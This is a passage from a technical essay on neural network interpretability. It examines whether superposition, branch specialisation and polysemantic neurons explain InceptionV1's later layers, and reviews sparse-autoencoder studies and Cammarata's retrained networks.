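|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Curve 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Colour 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Colour 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Fifth feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The first four features are fully localised. The fifth has a share of one half in each branch, the same as a feature spread evenly over all four neurons. Neurons A2 and B1 are now polysemantic, so the number of cleanly labelled neurons falls from four to two. Each feature's share in the branch where it is largest, averaged over the five features, falls much less, from 100 to 90 per cent.

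A later layer that receives both branches can still separate the features. Let a and b be the activations of A2 and B1. Then ReLU(a + b − 1) detects the fifth feature, ReLU(a − b) detects Curve 2 and ReLU(b − a) detects Colour 1. All three detectors work as long as no two of these features occur together. If Curve 2 and Colour 1 occur together, a and b are both 1 and the later layer detects the fifth feature instead.

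All three detectors need both activations. A neuron further along branch A receives a but not b, so it can't distinguish the fifth feature from Curve 2. Sharing neurons across branches is therefore a much bigger problem in the middle of a branch than at the end, where the branches join. The neurons that Voss and colleagues counted in InceptionV1 are at the ends of branches. Sharing still has a drawback there, because the branches can't exchange information and each has to detect the fifth feature separately.

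The network could avoid this duplication by placing the fifth feature on A1 and A2. Its localisation share in branch A would then be 100 per cent, although two neurons would again be polysemantic. But this placement may work poorly if the fifth feature often occurs together with curves. When some features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to occur together, training placed them at right angles if there was room, and it favoured overlap between features that never occurred together. In a branched network, the best feature to share neurons with may therefore belong to another family, and so to another branch. That would be a reason to expect cross-branch superposition, but it extrapolates from results in networks without branches.

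### The argument from depth

The usual explanation for why neurons become less specialised in deeper layers is that those layers have to represent more features than they have neurons. This argument has five premises, some better supported than others.

1. Features become rarer with depth. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a floppy ear, which is less common than an edge. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and they list estimating how sparse features are in real networks among the open questions.
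2. Deep layers have more useful features than neurons. Nobody has counted the features. InceptionV1's blocks also widen from 256 neurons in mixed3a to 512 in mixed4a, so for the shortage to get worse there, the number of features would have to more than double.
3. Training makes rare features share neurons when there are too few neurons to go round. Elhage and colleagues did measure this, but in toy networks.
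4. As a result, more neurons are polysemantic in deeper layers. Elhage and colleagues report such a rise in InceptionV1 as an empirical observation, without giving a figure. The observation does not establish the cause.
5. Some of the sharing crosses branches. The toy networks can't test this, and the evidence has to come from localisation shares in real ones, which Gorton and Bozoukov measured.

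Elhage and colleagues rely mainly on the first premise. They argue that polysemanticity rises with depth because features get rarer, and do not argue that deeper layers have more features. This is the better version of the argument, since their absolute-value networks went from entirely pure to entirely mixed neurons with no change in the number of features.

The argument's weakness is that it sets out to explain the rise in polysemanticity, so that rise supports its unmeasured premises only if other explanations do worse. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the explanation for InceptionV1 itself, including its famous cat-and-car neuron, and attributes the confusing late layers mainly to architectural problems. Measuring superposition directly would help, but in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) still saw a lack of principled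 methods for doing so, and proposed one that uses sparse autoencoders. Such a measure depends on the autoencoder recovering the right features.

Based on the toy models, Elhage and colleagues expect mixtures of experts to have less superposition than ordinary networks. An ordinary network computes every neuron for every input, even if most are inactive, so sharing neurons between features saves computation. If a network could skip inactive neurons, it could give each rare feature its own neuron with little extra computation. A mixture of experts comes closer to this because it skips whole groups of neurons for each input.

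### Sharing by accident

Features can also share a neuron when there are plenty of neurons for all of them. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. The random initial weights connect every feature weakly to many neurons. Some features happen to have their strongest connection to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights or activations, can cause features to share a neuron. A penalty proportional to the absolute size of the activations shrinks a feature's weak and strong connections by the same amount, while training to represent the feature strengthens its strongest connection most. The weak connections disappear and each feature keeps one neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start. If two features start with their strongest connection to the same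 neuron, both may keep it. Noise in the activations can have a similar effect.

If n features are assigned to m neurons at random, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features has a 1/m chance of sharing a neuron, so the expected number of these accidental collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 4,950/1,000, or about five colliding pairs, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. With 10,000 neurons, the chance of at least one collision is still about 39 per cent.

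These collisions persist because they cause no errors in the experiments, where each input contains a single feature. The network can tell the features apart through a few weak remaining connections or differences in the other neurons' activations. If the two features often occurred together, their shared neuron would cause errors, which training could reduce by separating them. How common incidental polysemanticity is in real networks therefore depends on how often features coincide and how long training continues. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* proposes it as an additional cause that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons.

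*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes the opposite case. In networks that started training with a negative bias, many neurons became monosemantic even when there were fewer neurons than features, without increasing the loss. Networks that started without this bias did not show the same effect. So some sharing is avoidable even when neurons are scarce, and sharing also occurs when there are plenty of them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which analyses how features compete for a limited number of dimensions, also acknowledges that polysemanticity has other causes.

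The two origins of polysemanticity can affect branches differently. If regularisation leaves each feature on one neuron, every feature lies entirely within one branch, and its localisation share stays at 100 per cent however many features use the same neuron. Incidental polysemanticity would therefore make specialisation harder to see without removing it. There is also no obvious reason for it to increase with depth, unless deeper features are rarer and so do less harm when they share a neuron.

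### How noise builds up over layers

Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them over many layers. If a layer has D neurons and z features are present in roughly random directions, reading one feature picks up interference of about √(z/D) from the others. With 1,000 neurons and ten features, the interference is about 0.1. A threshold in the next layer can remove most of it, but that layer also has to produce new features, which also overlap.

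Suppose a large network with D neurons per layer has to run T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer. Td is larger than D, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons, but only z circuits are active on any input. In the first layer, the active circuits leak into neurons that inactive circuits also use. The inactive circuits should output zeros, but their weights are still in the network. In the second layer, these weights turn the leakage into new signals, some of which disturb the active circuits.

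Without any filtering, the error would grow by a factor of roughly √(Td/D) per layer. This is greater than 1, so the noise would soon drown the signal. Activation functions can limit the growth if each inactive circuit stays at zero when its inputs are slightly wrong. Errors then pass only through neurons that some active circuit is using, and their typical size relative to the signal is around

√(zTd²/D²).

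With D = 1,000, d = 5 and z = 4, a thousand circuits give an error of about 0.3. They would need 5,000 neurons if they didn't share. With ten thousand circuits, the error is about 1, as large as the signal. These figures ignore constant factors. The number of circuits that a network can run grows roughly with the square of D, whereas the number of features it can store can grow exponentially.

Shi and colleagues describe a related result for certain families of yes-or-no tasks. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

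The noise that passes from circuit to circuit doesn't appear until the second layer, so it doesn't affect the absolute-value networks, which have one hidden layer. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage of a later toy model to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels. That model had seemed to provide stronger evidence of computation in superposition because it appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but its advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. The absolute-value experiment and hand-built constructions show that networks can compute in superposition, but it is less clear how often training produces such solutions in deep networks.

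Accumulating noise also complicates the argument from depth. Rarer features make overlap less harmful in deep layers, but errors from earlier layers make it more harmful. Which effect is larger depends on how well each layer removes errors from its inputs, and the single-layer toy models do not test this.

### Neurons or the residual stream

Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but mostly not in the hidden units of the feedforward blocks. The claim is limited to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

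The first of Linsefors's four reasons is that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. For example, the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 768 dimensions, while its 12 feedforward blocks have 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Each neuron writes to the stream in some direction, so there are 48 directions per dimension, and they would have to overlap even if every neuron were perfectly monosemantic.

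A network could use some of its neurons to remove the noise, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worth the neurons it would take. The remaining reason is that VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a network's weights into components, found fewer active components in the feedforward blocks than there were neurons. If the neurons were computing many more functions than their number, we would expect more components. However, the count would also be low if the method merged several functions into one component or missed rare ones.

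A fact does not need its own neuron, which answers the objection, taken up by Linsefors, that language models know more facts than they have neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper. The facts are unrelated, but the neuron does the same job in both. Combinations of such neurons can store many facts without any neuron having to represent several unrelated features.

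Linsefors's post drew no comments in its first days, and the two most relevant recent works came out in the months before it. Shone and Dunlap's results fit the post's conclusion. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Apart from sign and strength, a neuron writes the same vector to the residual stream each time it is active, so if two unrelated features shared it, one might expect to find traces of both. This test depends on both concepts being readable from the vector.

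Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take a different view of neurons, which they describe as polysemantic, contributing to several features depending on context. They agree with Linsefors about the residual stream. They argue that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between features would have to pass through the stream's limited number of dimensions and would interfere there.

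InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so its neurons must both compute features and carry them to the next block. Linsefors's argument therefore doesn't transfer to it directly. Its narrowest points are the bottlenecks inside the branches. In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch receives the 480 outputs of mixed3b through only 16 channels. Features from every family would probably overlap if they all had to be compressed into those channels. But a branch that uses only one family can discard most of the rest at the bottleneck, so specialisation may reduce the need for superposition inside a branch.

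## The later layers of InceptionV1, read with sparse autoencoders

Gorton and Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 and checked which branches each feature uses, so they did not have to label polysemantic neurons. Some features seem to be concentrated in one branch even late in the network, but the measured strength of that concentration depends heavily on how it is calculated.

### From a branched layer to a localisation share

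In mixed4d, the sixth of InceptionV1's nine blocks, the 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling branches output 112, 288, 64 and 64 numbers at each position in the image. The network joins these into one list of 528 numbers, x, which is one training example for the autoencoder. From each ImageNet photograph, Bozoukov took the ten positions with the highest norm (the strongest overall activation), because most of the others show background. Each autoencoder trained on about a billion lists.

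The autoencoder converts x into feature activations, z, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Bozoukov's dictionaries have 16 features per neuron, or 8,448 for the 528 neurons of mixed4d. The encoder computes a value for every feature, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's column of W_dec, which has one weight per neuron, and sums the results. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Because only 32 features can be used at a time, this error is smallest when the columns match combinations of activations that recur often.

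Gorton's autoencoders have no fixed limit on active features. They have a penalty in the loss instead:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant, λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Autoencoders of this kind often have many features that are never active. To avoid that, Bozoukov used TopK and made the encoder and decoder share weights.

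Neither method gives the autoencoder any information about branches. The researcher uses that information afterwards, comparing the weights on one branch's neurons in a feature's decoder column with those on all neurons. Gorton sets negative weights to zero and divides the norm of the branch's weights by the norm of the whole column.

A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. A feature has weights of 0.6 and 0.3 on two neurons in the 5×5 branch, and 0.3 and −0.6 on two neurons in the 3×3 branch. Gorton's method, which leaves out the negative weight, gives the 5×5 branch a share of 91 per cent with the usual norm. Including the negative weight reduces the share to 71 per cent. Also using squared weights instead of norms reduces it to 50 per cent, which seems the most natural description because the feature is equally strong in both branches.

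Negative weights can be evidence of cross-branch superposition, which is a reason to include them when measuring a feature's share in each branch. The argument for ignoring them is that neurons in InceptionV1 can't have negative activations, so a negative weight can only cancel part of what other features contribute. But a feature only needs to cancel something in another branch if features overlap there. Squaring the weights of both signs also makes a feature's shares in the four branches add up to 100 per cent, so an evenly spread feature has a share in each branch equal to that branch's share of the neurons.

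### Gorton's three layers

Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. This approach can't show whether a feature extends into other branches, because an autoencoder that receives only the 5×5 branch will place every feature entirely within it. Cross-branch superposition was much stronger than expected, so Gorton recommended training on the whole layer instead, as Bozoukov later did.

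Mixed4e looks similar to mixed3b, five blocks earlier, where the highest shares in the 5×5 branch are about 80 per cent. In mixed5b, the last block, only a small fraction of features are concentrated in one branch. Gorton suggests that superposition may have hidden branch specialisation in the later layers.

Mixed4e fits this suggestion well. If its neurons are more polysemantic than those of mixed3b but its features are about as localised, then the neurons are harder to label but the branches are still specialised. Mixed5b does not fit, because its features are spread across branches. If cross-branch superposition is responsible, it has removed most of the specialisation rather than hidden it.

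By this measure too, specialisation lasts for at least seven of the nine blocks and then drops within the last two, rather than fading steadily with depth. This reading is slightly generous, since the 80 per cent figure describes only the most localised features in mixed3b, and layers with similar extremes could have quite different averages.

The drop could have a cause specific to the end of the network. After mixed5b, InceptionV1 averages each neuron's activation over the image, and during training it applies dropout, which randomly deletes 40 per cent of these averages before the final classification. A feature on one neuron would disappear in 40 per cent of training steps, whereas a feature spread over ten neurons would almost never disappear completely. Dropout therefore favours spreading important features over several neurons, even if mixed5b has enough neurons for all its features.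 It is less certain that dropout also encourages spreading across branches, since a feature could use ten neurons in the same branch.

Gorton reports that the autoencoders found interpretable features throughout the network, and a separate post by Gorton traces a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. So the low shares in mixed5b probably don't mean that the autoencoder produced only noise there, although interpretable features are weaker evidence than they seem.

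### Animals in the 5×5 branches

Bozoukov's June 2025 workshop paper covers the five blocks from mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4a, the features found in the 5×5 branch support the earlier guess in *Branch Specialization* that this branch specialises in complex shapes. From mixed4b onwards, the 5×5 branch's features mostly concern animals. In mixed4b, it has features for animals in a particular pose or position, such as facing left or being on the right of the picture. In mixed4c, some features are like this and others are more general. In mixed4d and mixed4e, there appear to be features for particular species and dog breeds.

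Bozoukov gives only a few of the shares as numbers. In mixed4d, features for animal parts mostly have between 40 and 60 per cent of their weight on the 5×5 branch, and one animal feature in mixed4c has around 40 per cent. The table compares these results and Gorton's with what an evenly spread feature would score.

| Block | Neurons in the 5×5 branch | Even spread, squared weights | Even spread, norms | Reported result | Researcher |
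|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | 20% | 45% | highest shares about 80% | Gorton |
| mixed4c | 64 of 512 | 12.5% | 35% | one feature at about 40% | Bozoukov |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 12% | 35% | animal parts at 40–60% | Bozoukov |
| mixed4e | 128 of 832 | 15% | 39% | similar to mixed3b | Gorton |
| mixed5b | 128 of 1,024 | 12.5% | 35% | few features concentrated in any branch | Gorton |

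The 80 per cent in mixed3b is well above what an even spread would give under either calculation. If it is a ratio of norms, the 5×5 branch has 64 per cent of the squared weight but only 20 per cent of the neurons. This is good evidence that some curve features are concentrated in that branch, particularly as all 30 curve-related neurons are there too.

Bozoukov's shares are harder to judge because the paper doesn't give a formula. If they are shares of squared weight, 40 to 60 per cent in mixed4d is three to five times what an even spread would give, which would be strong specialisation. If they are ratios of norms, an even spread would already give 35 per cent, and the result would be much less impressive. Norm ratios would also weaken Bozoukov's conclusion that the 5×5 neurons represent a majority of the animal features, because a feature with a ratio of 0.6 has only 36 per cent of its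 squared weight in that branch.

The paper gives conflicting evidence about which calculation Bozoukov used. It describes the 40 per cent in mixed4c as a part of the feature's "total norm", which suggests a ratio of norms, but it also calls the 5×5 branch the largest contributor to this feature. These descriptions conflict if "largest" refers to whole branches. A norm ratio of 0.4 would give the 5×5 branch 16 per cent of the squared weight and leave 84 per cent to the other three branches, so at least one of them would have 28 per cent or more.

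Random directions provide a slightly better baseline than a perfectly even spread, because chance alone puts some of them mostly in one branch. In mixed4c, about one random direction in twenty would have a norm ratio of at least 0.4 in the 5×5 branch, which would be around 400 in a dictionary of 8,192 features. In mixed4d, practically no random direction would reach 0.5. This kind of chance therefore can't explain the upper half of Bozoukov's range, even by the less favourable calculation.

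That baseline is still right only if neurons in all branches have activations of similar size. Decoder weights reproduce the activations, so a branch with larger activations gets larger weights. Suppose the 5×5 neurons in mixed4d were typically twice as active as the others. A feature that used every neuron equally, relative to that neuron's normal range, would have a norm ratio of 0.6 in the 5×5 branch, at the top of Bozoukov's range. Dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation before calculating the shares would remove this effect, but Bozoukov doesn't mention doing so.

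"Animal" is also a problematic category because about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are animals, including about 120 dog breeds, so any branch in the later layers probably has many animal features. Selecting the most active positions may raise the number further, because it favours the main object over its surroundings. Showing that the 5×5 branch specialises in animals would require showing that animal features are less common in the other branches or have lower shares there. "Animals facing left" is a more informative category because it should be rarer, but it needs the same comparison. Bozoukov acknowledges that the selected examples and graphs are not a full taxonomy.

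### Do the same features return to the same kind of branch?

Bozoukov also claims that similar features appear in branches with the same filter width in successive blocks. The main evidence is a circuit that starts with two mixed4b features, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right. Both contribute to an animal feature in mixed4c, which in turn contributes to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. Bozoukov reports that all of these features mainly use neurons in the 5×5 branches.

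If this pattern is general, it is surprising, because the four branches join at the end of every block and each branch of the next block receives all their outputs. No special connection runs from one 5×5 branch to the next, so any preference would have to develop during training. Bozoukov appeals to the feedback loop proposed in *Branch Specialization*, in which specialisation in each half of a branch reinforces specialisation in the other. But that loop depends on the second half receiving no input from the other branches, whereas a branch in the next block receives input from all of them.

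To trace the circuit, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most related to a feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature whose direction was most similar to that vector. This procedure always finds some feature, even if the connection is weak. It also can't show whether connections between 5×5 branches are unusually strong, because that would require measuring connections to the other branches too. The labels are also a little uncertain, since Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature at one point as detecting animals near the bottom of the image and at another as detecting animal faces.

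The other evidence is a pair of UMAP plots, which place similar decoder columns close together in two dimensions. In both mixed4b and mixed4c, the animal features form a ring around the others. UMAP shows which points are neighbours fairly well, but it often distorts the overall shape, so two similar rings are weak evidence that the branches correspond.

Colour is a counterexample to the general claim, because it doesn't stay with one filter width throughout the network. In mixed3a, all nine detectors for colour versus black and white were in the 5×5 branch. In mixed4d, Bozoukov finds colour features largely in the 1×1 branch, which has 21 per cent of the block's neurons. This makes sense because a 1×1 filter can compare colours at a single position without using shape, whereas detecting an animal in a certain pose requires information from a wider area. Filter width may therefore influence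 the later blocks more than it seemed to influence mixed3a and mixed3b, and the animal features alone can't separate its effect from that of isolation between branches.

### Are the features real?

Everything so far assumes that the autoencoder's features are also the network's features. The usual evidence for this is that people can recognise what the features respond to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested that evidence by training autoencoders on language models with random weights.

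The models tested came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each sampled feature, one language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature, and then a model used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. In the largest models, these predictions were about as accurate for random versions as for trained ones. Accuracy fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred. In the smallest models, predictions were more accurate for the trained versions.

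A random network can produce readable features because its input already has structure. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, the activations it produces in later layers will also have something in common, whatever the weights are. The features of the random models were simpler than those of the trained models. They tended to respond to a single word or a few words at every depth, whereas features in the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average readability is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something about trained networks.

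They tested only language models, but the objection also applies to images. Photographs already contain edges, colours and textures, so an autoencoder trained on the activations of an untrained InceptionV1 might also find features that people can name. It might even find features concentrated in one branch, although no branch had learned a speciality, because autoencoders look for activations that vary together. For example, all 64 outputs of the 5×5 branch in mixed4d depend on the same 32-channel bottleneck and the same area of the image, so they may vary together more than they vary with the outputs of other branches, even if all the weights are random.

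Random weights would not explain why curve detectors in particular are in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. The objection matters more for general claims about how many features have high shares, which one would use to compare layers.

The localisation share also depends on the direction of the decoder column, and standard tests of autoencoders are surprisingly insensitive to that direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose decoder columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. On a language model, one of these scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an autoencoder without the restriction. A dictionary can therefore have interpretable features even if its columns have moved only modestly from random directions.

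Columns like these would make specialised branches look unspecialised. Suppose a feature lies entirely in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, but its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a random direction and the rest of the column points along the feature. About 64 per cent of the column's squared length is then random, and only 12 per cent of that part falls in the branch. The branch's share of squared weight would be 0.64 × 0.12 + 0.36, or about 44 per cent, instead of the correct 100 per cent. Some of the apparent cross-branch superposition could be an artefact of such columns. Comparing each column with its starting value would be an easy way to check.

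Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types mainly found the most common ones. TopK, the type that Bozoukov used, recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them.

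This is a particular problem for comparisons across depth. If features become rarer in deeper layers, as the argument from superposition assumes, autoencoders will probably miss more of them there. A fall in localisation between mixed4e and mixed5b could then be partly due to a worse dictionary. Missed features can also distort the ones that remain. If a snout feature in one branch and a fur feature in another nearly always occur together, an autoencoder may merge them to save one of its 32 places. The merged feature would have weight in both branches, although each original feature had weight in only one.

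Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different dictionaries if their random starting weights differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that some features in one run have no counterpart in another. Many of these unmatched features are interpretable, so one can't dismiss them all as noise. A single autoencoder per layer gives a sample of the possible features, and another run might give a different distribution of shares.

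Choosing the best of several dictionaries is not straightforward either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared standard quality measures for autoencoders on image models, including how sparse the features are and how little their directions overlap. It also used language models to describe features from captions of image patches, and checked this method in a study with human participants. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with the scores from this method.

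Even a perfect dictionary would not show whether superposition is the reason for low shares. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition. The dictionary's size doesn't help answer this either, because Bozoukov set it to 16 times the number of neurons before training.

### What would settle it

A decisive measurement would start by training several autoencoders on each of the nine blocks, in more than one size and from different random initial weights. The main analysis would include only features that recur across runs, and a separate analysis would cover the others. For each feature, the researcher would scale the neurons to the same variance and calculate the share of squared weight in each of the four branches, including negative weights. The researcher should publish the whole distribution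 for each block, because readers can infer little about the other features from the top few.

Running the same procedure on an untrained InceptionV1 would show how much concentration the wiring alone produces. A second baseline could use random directions that follow the correlations between the trained layer's activations, similar to one of the ways Korznikov and colleagues chose their random decoder columns. Specialisation produced by training should exceed both baselines.

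Branch specialisation requires features of one type to cluster in the same branch, so concentration alone doesn't establish it. To test for it, someone who doesn't know the shares would have to label a random sample of features. One could then check whether, say, features for left-facing animals are in the 5×5 branch more often than other features. Repeating this in networks whose branches all have the same filter width would separate the effect of isolation from that of width.

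The simplest way to test whether superposition causes the low shares in mixed5b is to retrain InceptionV1 with two or four times as many neurons in every branch of that block, keeping everything else the same. If features spread across branches because neurons are scarce, their shares should rise relative to the baselines as the block gets wider. A second set of networks without dropout would test the other explanation. If Cammarata is right that architectural problems, not superposition, made the late layers confusing, fixing those problems should make the features cleaner without adding neurons.

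## InceptionV1 retrained with newer architectural components

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer components and reports that the new version's last layer is almost entirely readable, although the network is no larger than the original and was trained on the same photographs. The result contradicts a view of InceptionV1 that Cammarata helped establish in the 2020 paper *Zoom In*.

### Two examples of superposition

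The best-known polysemantic neuron, number 55 in mixed4e, responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, which seemed to have nothing in common. Researchers can find out what activates a neuron by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the neuron is as active as possible. For neuron 55, this produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues regarded such neurons as a serious obstacle because, if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the connection between them represents 25 relationships.

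Their other example is a circuit in which a mixed4c neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer doesn't have another pure car detector, and the car signal instead spreads to several neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. Olah and colleagues thought an inability to tell cars from dogs was unlikely to explain this, since the network had already separated out the cars before mixing them in again. They suggested that the mixing saves neurons, and called it superposition.

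The last layer seemed even harder to understand. Researchers thought at the time that people could understand only about 5 per cent of its neurons, according to Gao (高, 2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Superposition became the leading explanation, and many researchers began to study sparse autoencoders instead of the neurons themselves.

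### What changed in the new version

Cammarata now attributes InceptionV1's messy later layers to architectural problems that made them "overflow", and to weak tools that made them look more chaotic than they were. Since 2014, engineers have changed the design of image networks to help deep layers learn. When InceptionV1 is retrained with such changes, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers, so retraining alone doesn't explain the improvement.

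Cammarata calls the changes ordinary improvements. Gao mentions ConvNeXt, an image network from 2022, as an example of a modern architecture with more than 99 per cent readable neurons in its last layer. Two of the main differences from ConvNeXt are that InceptionV1 has no residual connections and normalises activations, or rescales them to a standard range, only near the start. To help InceptionV1 learn, its designers attached two small extra classifiers to its middle layers during training. ConvNeXt also lacks InceptionV1's parallel branches with different filter widths, so how much of the old design a retrained network keeps matters for branch specialisation.

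The 99 per cent figure is a judgement by Cammarata's team, in an essay that Cammarata describes as informal and a working hypothesis. Gao describes the standard as whether one can find a fairly clear explanation for a neuron, and people who expect neurons to make sense may apply it leniently.

The 5 per cent figure came from the original InceptionV1 studied with older tools, while the 99 per cent figure came from new networks studied with newer tools. Gao reports that the newer tools also make the original InceptionV1 much more readable, but doesn't say by how much. If they raised the figure for its last layer from 5 to 60 per cent, for example, the tools would account for 55 percentage points of the improvement and the architecture for only 39.

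An automatic score would allow a fairer comparison. Network Dissection, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), compares where a neuron is active with where people have marked a concept, such as an object, texture or colour. Network Dissection found single neurons significantly more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. One could apply the method to the last layers of the old and new networks without knowing which was which. But it can only find concepts on its list, so it would miss a perfectly consistent detector of an unlisted shape.

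A stricter test is to write a description of each neuron and measure how well it predicts the neuron's response to new images. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used such prediction tests for language models. For the image networks, someone who doesn't know the neuron's architecture or layer could make the predictions.

### A detector of V shapes

According to Cammarata's new interpretation, neuron 55 detects a V shape rather than cats or cars. Gao writes that the pointed face of a fox, flames, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat activate it. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, inhibit it.

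According to this account, the old method misled researchers because it allowed any pixel change that raised the activation. ImageNet has so many photographs of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images it generated. Cammarata's team restricted the method to follow the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most strongly, which the original description had left out.

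The round shapes are useful evidence about the neuron's weights, but later layers can't use them. After the ReLU, a ball gives the same zero as any other picture that doesn't activate the neuron.

The whiskers are harder to dismiss, because if adding them to an image raises the activation, the neuron does respond to whiskers, at least in artificial images. It might respond strongly to V shapes and weakly to parts of cats. Gao's examples also don't include cat legs, which fit the new description less obviously than a fox's face does.

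Choosing a description after looking at the images is also risky because a shape as common as a V appears in many photographs. A real V detector should respond to plain drawings of a V, and its response should weaken as the V opens into a curve. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors with drawings of this kind, rotated photographs, and weights they wrote by hand to imitate the detectors, and neuron 55 should be tested in the same way.

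Cammarata's interpretation is fairly easy to check because neuron 55 is in the 1×1 branch of mixed4e. InceptionV1 lists the outputs of each block in the order 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling, and the first 256 outputs of mixed4e belong to the 1×1 branch. The neuron therefore has just one weight for each of the 528 outputs of mixed4d and can't compare neighbouring positions, so it can detect a V only through mixed4d neurons that already respond to pointed shapes or to the sides of a V. If its largest positive weights come from such neurons, Cammarata is probably right. If they come from one group of neurons for parts of cats and another for parts of cars, the original description was better.

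### The car circuit again

Cammarata's team also re-examined the car circuit. Gao reports that they used automated agents to trace gradients and ablate connections. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, which can be either a car or a dog. The signal then passes to separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. The old method of generating images nearly always produced a dog because ImageNet has many more photographs of dogs than of cars.

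To see how the two explanations differ, suppose three neurons each respond to a different dog breed with an activation of 1, and a car activates all three at 0.5. A later neuron could detect the car by adding the three activations, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU, which gives 0.5 for a car and 0 for any one breed. If the network stores the car in these neurons, it should have a later neuron that works roughly like this. In Cammarata's explanation, the later car detector instead combines "faces the camera", which is useful in its own right, with other evidence such as wheels.

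Cammarata says that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons. This is better evidence than a new label for the neurons, but the search would have to be thorough because many later neurons could each use part of the combination. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit with the right shape, and never saw another one. The case for superposition in InceptionV1 therefore had much less direct support than its influence suggests.

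Retraining the network from new random starting weights is another test. If unrelated features share neurons only because they don't interfere, many combinations should work almost equally well, and cars should share neurons with a different feature after retraining. If cars share neurons with front-facing dogs in nearly every run, a common shape is a better explanation. The pairings would not be completely random even under superposition, since the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to overlap features that never occurred together. But ImageNet has hundreds of categories that rarely share a photograph with a car, so getting dogs every time would still be surprising.

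### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends its original job to similar cases, then extends those cases in turn. Gao describes a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, then spreads to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might think the combination arbitrary. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on. Cammarata has since watched neurons grow during training and says that the pattern holds everywhere.

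Under recursive generalization, each new feature that a neuron comes to detect must resemble one it already detects. Superposition requires only that features sharing a neuron be unlikely to interfere with each other. Incidental polysemanticity, which starts by accident, doesn't require resemblance either.

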